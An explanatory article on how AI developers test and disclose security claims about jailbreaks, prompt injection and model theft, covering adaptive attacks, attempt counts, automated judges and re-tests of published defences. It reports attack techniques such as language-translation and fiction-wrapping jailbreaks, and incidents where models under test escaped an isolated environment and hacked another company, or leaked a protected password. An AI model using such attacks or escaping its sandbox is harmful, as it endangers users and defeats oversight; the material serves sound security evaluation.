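# Public Disclosure of AI Security Evaluations and Developer-Only Assessment

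## What an AI security claim is and what can be disclosed about it

Companies that build large AI models test them for security and publish part of what they find, usually as short security claims. A security claim states that an AI system, or the company holding it, withstands a particular kind of attack. For example, a company may claim that its chatbot refuses most requests for help with a cyberattack, or that its AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) ignores malicious instructions on a web page. Often the developer alone chooses the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass. Such a developer-only assessment may be accurate, but a reader who has only the final figure cannot tell. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about how much more developers should disclose.

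Every security claim depends on a threat model, which specifies the attackers the claim covers, with their skill, access and resources, and those it leaves out. A filter that stops an unskilled teenager may do nothing against an intelligence service. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how a developer can make its threat model explicit. It advises developers to turn a usage rule, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the system prevent such use, and then to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

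### The kinds of claim

The most familiar claims concern jailbreaks. Developers add safeguards to a model, such as input and output filters, to block misuse or hijacking. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

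In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, while in a prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material that an agent reads, hoping to make it act against the user. Developers tend to report resistance to prompt injection as an attack success rate, the share of attacks or test scenarios in which the attacker succeeds under stated rules. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5. The figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

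Claims about model theft concern the company more than the product. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers. All except the policy of Naver, a Korean company, include measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights. Figures on how well such measures work are rare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the company's new protections but gives no measure of how much harder theft has become.

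Developers also make claims about the sealed environments where they test dangerous abilities. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its hacking tests ran "in a highly isolated environment" whose only network access was a route for installing software packages. It was explaining how models under test had found a previously unknown flaw in that route, reached the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face.

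The last kind of claim places a model's own hacking ability above or below a danger level. It counts as a security claim because the level determines which protections the developer must provide. Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a "High" model needs robust safeguards before release, while a "Critical" model, which could open a new route to severe harm without ready precedent, needs them even during development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that family of models High for cybersecurity in July 2026, and the company rated Astra Critical two months later. Underestimating a model's ability is the more serious mistake in such ratings, and a careless test can easily lead to it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that evaluators who fail to draw out a model's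 full performance can miss some of its capabilities.

Outsiders can check some of these claims far more easily than others. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public chatbot, but outsiders need an invitation to inspect the company's key management or test network. If they measure hacking ability on the public product, they are testing the model with its safeguards in place. For claims about theft, isolation and capability, readers therefore depend much more on what the developer chooses to disclose.

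### What a developer can disclose

Any AI security claim rests on pass criteria, a test environment, the attackers' method and effort, summary results, and raw records. A developer can publish any of these without the rest. Suppose a company announces that "our agent resists 99% of attacks", then publishes these items one at a time.

On its own, the sentence supports almost no conclusion, because a reader does not know what counted as an attack, what counted as resisting one, or whether the 99% refers to attempts, scenarios or attackers.

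Now the company publishes its pass criteria. An attack counted as successful only if the agent sent customer data to an outside address, and the company decided before testing to accept a success rate of up to 2%. The reader learns that an agent that deleted a folder on an attacker's orders would have counted as resisting. If the company can show when it set the 2% limit, the reader also learns that it did not choose the limit to fit the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, similarly asks developers to report which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong.

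Disputes over real jailbreaks often depend on such criteria. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to the article, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. Those remaining outputs might qualify as a jailbreak if the term covers any answer on a forbidden subject, but on Anthropic's account they do not if it requires real help towards serious harm.

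The next part of the claim is the test environment, which includes the exact version of the agent, the tools it had, the safeguards in force and the setting. Our company's agent handled email in a mock office with every filter switched on. This gives a customer who wants help with email some reason to think the figure is relevant, but very little to one who wants an agent to browse the web. Results can differ greatly between settings. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment, while on a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards the attackers' success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A model's name may not identify the configuration either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a claim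 about resistance to misuse has to specify which form it covers.

The company then discloses that its testers took 500 attacks from a year-old list and tried each one once. This weakens the claim considerably. Real attackers retry, and competent ones use adaptive attacks, which they adjust to the particular defence. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would get through about 63% of the time. The company's data cannot confirm or rule out that estimate, because the testers never retried an attack.

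Summary results add counts, breakdowns and a statement of uncertainty to the single percentage. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. The same calculation for 5 successful attacks out of 500 gives a true success rate between roughly 0.4% and 2.3%, so the company cannot be sure it met its own 2% bar. The breakdown may matter more. Suppose 20 of the 500 attacks hid their instructions in calendar invitations, and all 5 successes were among those 20. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who knows this can use only invitations and succeed a quarter of the time.

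With the raw records, meaning the transcripts, logs and individual scores, a reader can redo the scoring. For example, the agent might never have opened the message carrying the attack in 100 of the 500 runs, and the company might have counted those runs as resistance. Removing them changes the result from 5 successful attacks in 500 to 5 in 400, and the resistance rate from 99% to 98.75%. The change is small here, but nobody could have known that without checking the records. A reader still cannot tell from the records whether the company handed over all of them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the challenge of confirming that nothing material is missing the "completeness problem". The records also cannot cover attacks that nobody tried or future versions of the agent.

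### Who makes, checks and relies on the claims

Developers know their systems best and have the most at stake in the results of an assessment. Many also write the standards they must meet. Under most of the policies that METR compares, the developer drafts and interprets its own standard and can amend it. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal group reviews and approves the threat models used to set the danger levels.

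A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. Examples include METR, Apollo Research (which looks for covert misbehaviour by models) and Irregular (cybersecurity), according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI. An evaluator's access determines what it can establish. With black-box access it sends inputs and sees outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access it can examine the weights, the training data and the developer's internal findings. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

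Some evaluators embed staff in the developer's company, where they can read records that stay within the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, available through beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, which lets the public judge the report even though it cannot see the evidence.

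Governments have set up their own institutes. According to Hurel and colleagues, the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Both countries belong to the International Network, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a US request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

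Customers have to decide whether to trust an agent with their email, but few have the expertise to test it properly. Investors and insurers face a similar problem. The public is in the weakest position, because a stolen model or hijacked agent can harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

### To publish or to assess in private

The case for publishing starts from the developer's conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to allow a launch, and they think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to the drugmaker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest testers also make mistakes, which other researchers can find only if they can see how the work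 was done. Publication may even help a developer whose model is safer than its critics suppose, because good evidence guards against too much caution as well as too little.

However, publishing the details can do harm. A working jailbreak is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and a full account of a successful test campaign would show attackers what to do. Publication can also spoil the test. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, which evaluators call contamination, that model's scores become much less meaningful. Disclosure can also help rivals. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and theft of the model itself among developers' reasons for restricting access. Brundage and colleagues distrust self-assessment, but they accept that many of the relevant details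 are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that an independent auditor examine the confidential details and publish conclusions.

These arguments apply to different layers. An attacker learns little from the rule for what counts as a successful attack, but may learn everything he needs from the transcript of one. Blanket secrecy is therefore as hard to defend as blanket openness, and most practice lies between the two. ISED, which wants transparency as the default, recommends a form of tiered disclosure, with different amounts of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who needs full details of the vulnerabilities to fix them. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer omit hazardous details from its public report if it gives them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement.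 techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute chose to publish selected results but keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a new flaw tells the developer first and the public later, after allowing time for a fix. OpenAI roughly followed this process with the flaw its models had used to reach the internet. On 21 July 2026 it said only that it had informed the software's maker. A week later it named the product, Artifactory, and Fortune (2026) reported that the maker, JFrog, had confirmed a fix. Hugging Face's account had mentioned an unspecified package proxy, and Fortune pressed OpenAI for more information because the accounts differed. OpenAI published its technical report in late August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, still pointed to things the company had not disclosed.

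## How the design of a test changes the score

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. The paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions instead, and averages 12.7%. The paper also gives a figure of 100%, because all 22 models committed every violation on the contest's list. All three figures are correct, and a developer could publish any of them as an attack success rate.

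Published success rates usually count goals rather than attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A goal might be to obtain instructions for building a phishing site, and the attacker achieves it if any permitted attempt works. The rate is the number of goals achieved divided by the number tried. A tester can raise or lower it by changing the attacks, the number of attempts, the safeguards, the list of goals or the judge, without changing the model.

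### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The easiest test to run uses a list of existing attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began with such a list when it tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent does office, travel, messaging or banking tasks and encounters data containing an attack. The strongest attack on the list succeeded 11% of the time. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff and the UK institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which the two teams had not used to develop them. This version of Sonnet resisted the old attacks better than its predecessor, so a report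 based only on those attacks would have shown a real improvement but left out most of the risk.

Attackers can also learn while they attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests this by having one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the defending model reviews conference papers and the attacker tries to get it to accept a bad one. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds. After each round it receives the defender's reply and the scorer's feedback and writes a new attack, while the defender starts every round with no memory of the last. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles altogether.

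Attackers succeeded in 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini when only the first round is counted. Over 15 rounds, the success rates range from 8.3% to 19.0% in the ICML abstract. The full paper reports 7.9% to 16.8% because its main scoring rule excludes thirteen battles that had ended as successes. The total number of successes was still rising at round 15.

Fifteen rounds give an attacker both more tries and more knowledge, so Jain and colleagues tested the two effects separately on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The samples are small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

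The choice of attacking model also affects the score. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17, so a developer that tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported about a third of the rate. Saved attacks are also less effective against other models. When the researchers replayed successful sequences, 67% of trials succeeded again against the original model, but only 12% succeeded against a different one. Testing a new model with attacks collected on older ones may therefore make it look more secure than it is.

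Anthropic accepts much of this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) warns that fixed datasets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", and it includes results from Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan. Even adaptive tools go out of date. Given 200 attempts, Shade never hijacked Opus 4.5 while the model operated a computer with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it acts). Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. A few months later VentureBeat reported the 78.6% rate against Opus 4.6, also with extended thinking and 200 attempts. Those two figures alone don't show whether the newer model was weaker or the attacks were better.

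### The number of attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 included a chart of results at one, ten and a hundred attempts, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. With p = 0.047, the formula gives 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, for ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953^100, or about 99%, for a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is close to the reported result, but the prediction for a hundred is far too high.

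The explanation is probably what the test counted as an attempt. According to Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that contestants had written against many models, and kept those that worked on several of them. Each attempt is one attack from this pool, whereas the attacker in the battles between models studies a refusal and tries something cleverer. The scenarios also differ. If some are easy to break and others nearly impossible, the easy ones are broken early and later attempts go mostly into the hard ones.

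Allowing more attempts can raise the measured success rate considerably. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the average success rate for one attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts it is 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or about 34%, and after a hundred it is close to 63%, because an attempt has succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable scenarios.

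| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The numbers in this illustration were chosen to fit, and nobody has shown that 37% of the scenarios are immune. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic model in which the chance of success varies smoothly from request to request. Under that model, the share of unbroken requests eventually shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. For Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at a hundred. If it shrank by the same factor again, it would be about 21% at a thousand, and the attacker would have succeeded in 79% of scenarios.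 The simple mixture would still give 63%. That is a large difference for a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email, and the three published numbers are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

More data per scenario can help. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a cruder method. They assume that attempts on the same request are independent, so the method does not cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

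The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the same researchers found that a method that randomly changes the text of a request did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A defender who compared the two on one attempt would have misjudged which was the greater threat.

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when each attack gets a different number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that had reported 89% success for a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a rival, GCG. The paper had scored Generation Exploitation on the most harmful of 392 responses to each request, but GCG on a single response. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also tried simply sending Llama 2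 each undisguised request 50 times with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, although with a different judge.

CAISI also repeated its attacks on agents. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If all the tasks had been equally vulnerable, 25 independent attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so here too some tasks were much harder for the attacker than others.

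### Safeguards and scenarios

Testing a bare model and testing the finished product measure different things. Results for the bare model matter to customers who build agents on it without the developer's filters, and to anyone who wants to know how much protection remains if those filters fail. People using the developer's own app need the results with safeguards on. Anthropic published both for its Chrome browser extension. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older safeguards had added almost no protection, which readers could not have learned from a single figure for the finished product.

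In the browser test that Anthropic's system card describes, the attacker has 100 attempts in each web environment, but the 1.4% is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded. If every attack had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about 76% of the time. The true figure may be far lower, because the successes could come from a few weak environments, but a reader cannot work it out from the average. The 1.4% also can't be compared directly with the 63% for a hundred attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, because the 63% counts whole scenarios rather than single attacks.

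Safeguards often help against one kind of attack but not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to none against the paper reviewer, where attackers forge new scores, but stayed at 18 of 45 against the coding assistant with the password. Depending on which scenarios it included, a developer could honestly report that this safeguard cut successful attacks by about a third, eliminated them, or had no effect.

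The choice of scenarios can also reverse a comparison between models. In a larger follow-up, attackers got the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in 3 of 60. In the paper reviewer scenario, they succeeded in none of 60 battles against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. Either model would look much safer than the other if a tester used only the scenario where it did better. The average over all 21 scenarios does not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers revised the scenarios during development to avoid ones that were too easy or too hard.

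An average can also give trivial and serious harm the same weight. CAISI's repeated test averaged 57% across five tasks, which included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and copying and deleting a user's files before demanding a ransom. The agent often ran the malicious program, and CAISI singled out that task as both likely to succeed and highly consequential, which can't be seen from the average.

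Some security tests include requests that a model need not refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a large jailbreak study and found questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine is behaving properly, but the study would count each answer as a successful attack. A developer could also make its model look safer by filling its test with crude requests that any model would refuse.

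A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. A useful report therefore includes results on legitimate work. Anthropic reported both measures for its coding tool. Two additions to the instructions raised Opus 4.5's refusal rate for malicious requests from 77.8% to 97.35%, while its success rate on harmless and borderline requests rose from 93.07% to 96.52%.

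### Who or what judges success

Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so most testers use software to decide which attacks worked. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these automated judges on responses from three small open models. One looked only for refusal phrases and counted any response without them as a successful attack. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3, instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing.

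For attacks that translate a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, the success rate was 96.0% by the phrase search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because the model had not refused, but an attacker would have gained nothing from them. Qwen3 was more lenient than the classifier on an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, where it found 37.3% success and the classifier found none. Without careful human labels for the same responses, nobody can say how often either was wrong.

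Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage a faulty judge does. If a is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − a)

In one example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge scores 80% of attacks correctly on each. On the first system, the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks but counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognizes 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. The second system appears safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

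False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures would report a success rate of almost 6%, and about 85% of the successes it reported would be false. Anthropic chose to err towards false alarms in its browser test. It used another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, and said that Haiku sometimes reports attacks that failed but misses hardly any that worked. Overcounting is the right way to err for a security claim, provided the judge really does miss so few.

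A judge that misses attacks is more dangerous, and Rando and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. An attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to label the answer harmless. And if the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, the filter will block the answers the judge would have caught and let through those it would miss, so the defence will score nearly perfectly whether or not it is secure.

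Fixed rules avoid some of these problems but have their own. Jain and colleagues used programs that search the defender's output for a particular secret or decision. Their main rules found 108 successful attacks in 945 battles, while a broader search of everything the defender wrote found 152. One of the main rules ignored text close to words that signal a refusal, and one of those words appeared in the protected email address. The broader search also has faults, since it counts an attack as successful when the defender merely repeats something the attacker typed. The ranking of the models changed too. Under the main rules, attackers beat Opus 25 times and GPT-5.4 30 times, but under the broader search they beat Opus 48 times and GPT-5.4 34 times.

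ISED therefore asks evaluators to publish the judge's instructions and version, and to state how extensively people checked its decisions. This would place little burden on developers, and it would let outsiders see whether the developers had counted silence, nonsense or a translation exercise as a breach.

### What a sample can establish

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample of possible attacks, so its score needs a confidence interval. The simplest 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate in n trials. For the model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, this is 83% plus or minus 7.4 points. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small samples and extreme rates, gives the 74% to 89% in ISED's example.

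Quadrupling the number of trials only halves the width of the confidence interval, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. When Jain and colleagues increased the number of battles from 5 to 60 for each of nine pairings of scenario and defender, the average width fell from 57 percentage points to 18. If an attacker wins none of five battles, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%.

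The simple formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the true success rate must be zero. A better approach is to find the true rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes in n trials, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound of about 2.3% for Opus 5, based on the zero successes in 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder reported.

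The 0% result for Opus 4.5 operating a computer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test probably had only 14 scenarios. Every other rate after 200 attempts in that test is a whole number of fourteenths: 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, however many attempts the attacker had in each scenario. In the same table of Anthropic's system card, the older Sonnet 4.5 was hijacked more often with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but that would be a difference of one scenario.

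A public challenge produced a much larger sample. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it reveal them. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, all unsuccessful. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the success rate at 3/6,000, or one in 2,000 emails. At that rate, an attacker who sent 2,000 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

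The bound also depends on treating the emails as independent draws from the attacks the agent will face in future, but they were not independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), the organiser's account from February, describes one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. If the proper unit is the person rather than the email, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

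The conditions were also unusual, since an ordinary assistant would meet one malicious message among hundreds of real ones. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like prompt injections, and around the 500th it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Memory can change the result considerably. In one comparison by Jain and colleagues, attackers given the same instructions won 57% of battles against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against one that remembered them.

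Most of the challengers also tried only once. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once, and says that with unlimited funds he would have had the agent answer every message. The bound of one in 2,000 applies to people who behave like these challengers and get as little feedback, not to a professional who studies the agent for a month or a program that rewrites its attack after each reply. Opus 4.6, in the role of the coding assistant with the password, lost 9 of its first 15 battles against such programs. In one, it refused to share the password, then printed it in full while explaining how to encode special characters.

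## The case for publishing methods as well as results

Readers can account for a developer's choice of attacks, number of attempts, scenarios and judge only if the developer publishes those choices. Developers often reply that details of their defences and tests would help attackers. People have debated that argument since the nineteenth century, and most computer security specialists now think secrecy is a poor foundation for security.

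### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher must remain secure even if an enemy steals its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used."

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher's security should depend only on the secrecy of its key, a short piece of information that correspondents can change whenever they like. It should not depend on the secrecy of the design, which all users share. An army that loses a key can choose another the same day. If its cipher is safe only while the design is secret, the army has to replace the whole system once the enemy captures one device. Designs are also hard to keep secret because so many people handle them.

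Security specialists call reliance on a hidden design "security by obscurity". *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which applies the security field's experience to AI, concedes that secrecy can help when a company adds it to the best protections available, because attackers must first work out how the system operates. The paper objects to secrecy as the main protection. The owner of a hidden system can easily feel safer than they are, and outsiders cannot correct the mistake. A flaw is a vulnerability even if no one has yet found an attack that uses it. Hiding the flaw keeps it from people who would fix it, while an attacker may still find it.

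Much of modern security practice follows from this. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and researchers present new attacks at conferences. NIST, the US standards agency, chooses cryptographic algorithms through public competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. Businesses that keep the rest of their systems secret still use algorithms that have withstood this scrutiny. The same paper also recommends that designers publish threat models complete enough for anyone who thinks of a new threat to tell whether the design covers it. It finds that AI researchers have put more work into stating their systems' guarantees than into describing the limits of those guarantees.

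Openness helps only if capable people examine what is published. The paper cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only when people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. Even careful study can miss serious flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that substantially weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed HAWK for years without finding the problem, and Anthropic's model found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Publishing the scheme didn't guarantee that anyone would find the flaw, but it let outsiders find it before anyone's security depended on HAWK.

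### Twelve defences, tested again

AI researchers often publish a defence along with the test it passed, which lets others repeat the test with better attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The fourteen researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the new tests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

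For each defence, the researchers followed the original evaluation and sometimes added other benchmarks. They then picked the general attack method that seemed most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. Some methods were automated, while others relied on people, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence and not just the scoring software.

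| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the new automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that remind the model of its proper task or tell it to avoid harm | 3 | Over 95% |
| Extra training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task for the other |

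The old and new results often differed greatly. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist hijacking, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks in the same setting raised the rate to 96%.

In this re-test, the researchers could keep most of the conditions the same and change the attacks because the developers had described both their defences and their evaluations. Had the developers published only their near-zero results, outsiders would have had little basis for challenging them. Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, was the only one of the twelve defences that was not public. Keeping its design secret did not stop the researchers from beating it more than 90% of the time, because they could submit text and see its verdicts.

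Results for MELON, one of the hidden checks, give a rough idea of how much secrecy can add. MELON runs an agent a second time with a substitute task and looks for suspicious actions that occur in both runs. It works best if the attacker does not know about the substitute. In a test on one open model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so secrecy stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is a real benefit, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* acknowledges, but no company could responsibly rely on it as the basis of its security.

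These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The researchers gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and they chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, not to represent what companies deploy. They also warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the tests differed. A large AI company may combine several defences with account bans and human monitoring. However, the study gives a strong reason to doubt a near-zero attack success rate reported only by the defence's own developer, because so many of those reported rates were far below what determined attackers achieved.

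Developers can miss weaknesses in their own work even when they use the right kind of test. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied defences against inputs altered to make a machine-learning model err. They defeated 13 defences from leading conferences, although the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence.

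Nasr and colleagues want developers to spend time attacking their own defences, which developers know better than anyone. They also want developers to release the code and make the defences easy for others to try, and companies to give human testers the details of any defence in the system. Part of their reason is that people outperformed automated attacks. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

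Critics of openness can fairly reply that years of published failures have not produced reliable defences. Publication can reveal that a defence is weak, but someone still has to invent a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues themselves complain that researchers now test language model defences less well, in one respect, than they tested image classifiers a decade ago, because they reuse general-purpose attacks without adapting them.

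### The Gray Swan competitions

An organiser can publish much of its method while restricting the attacks themselves, as Gray Swan does with its competitions. The spring 2025 contest drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models across 44 scenarios and offered $171,800 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed.

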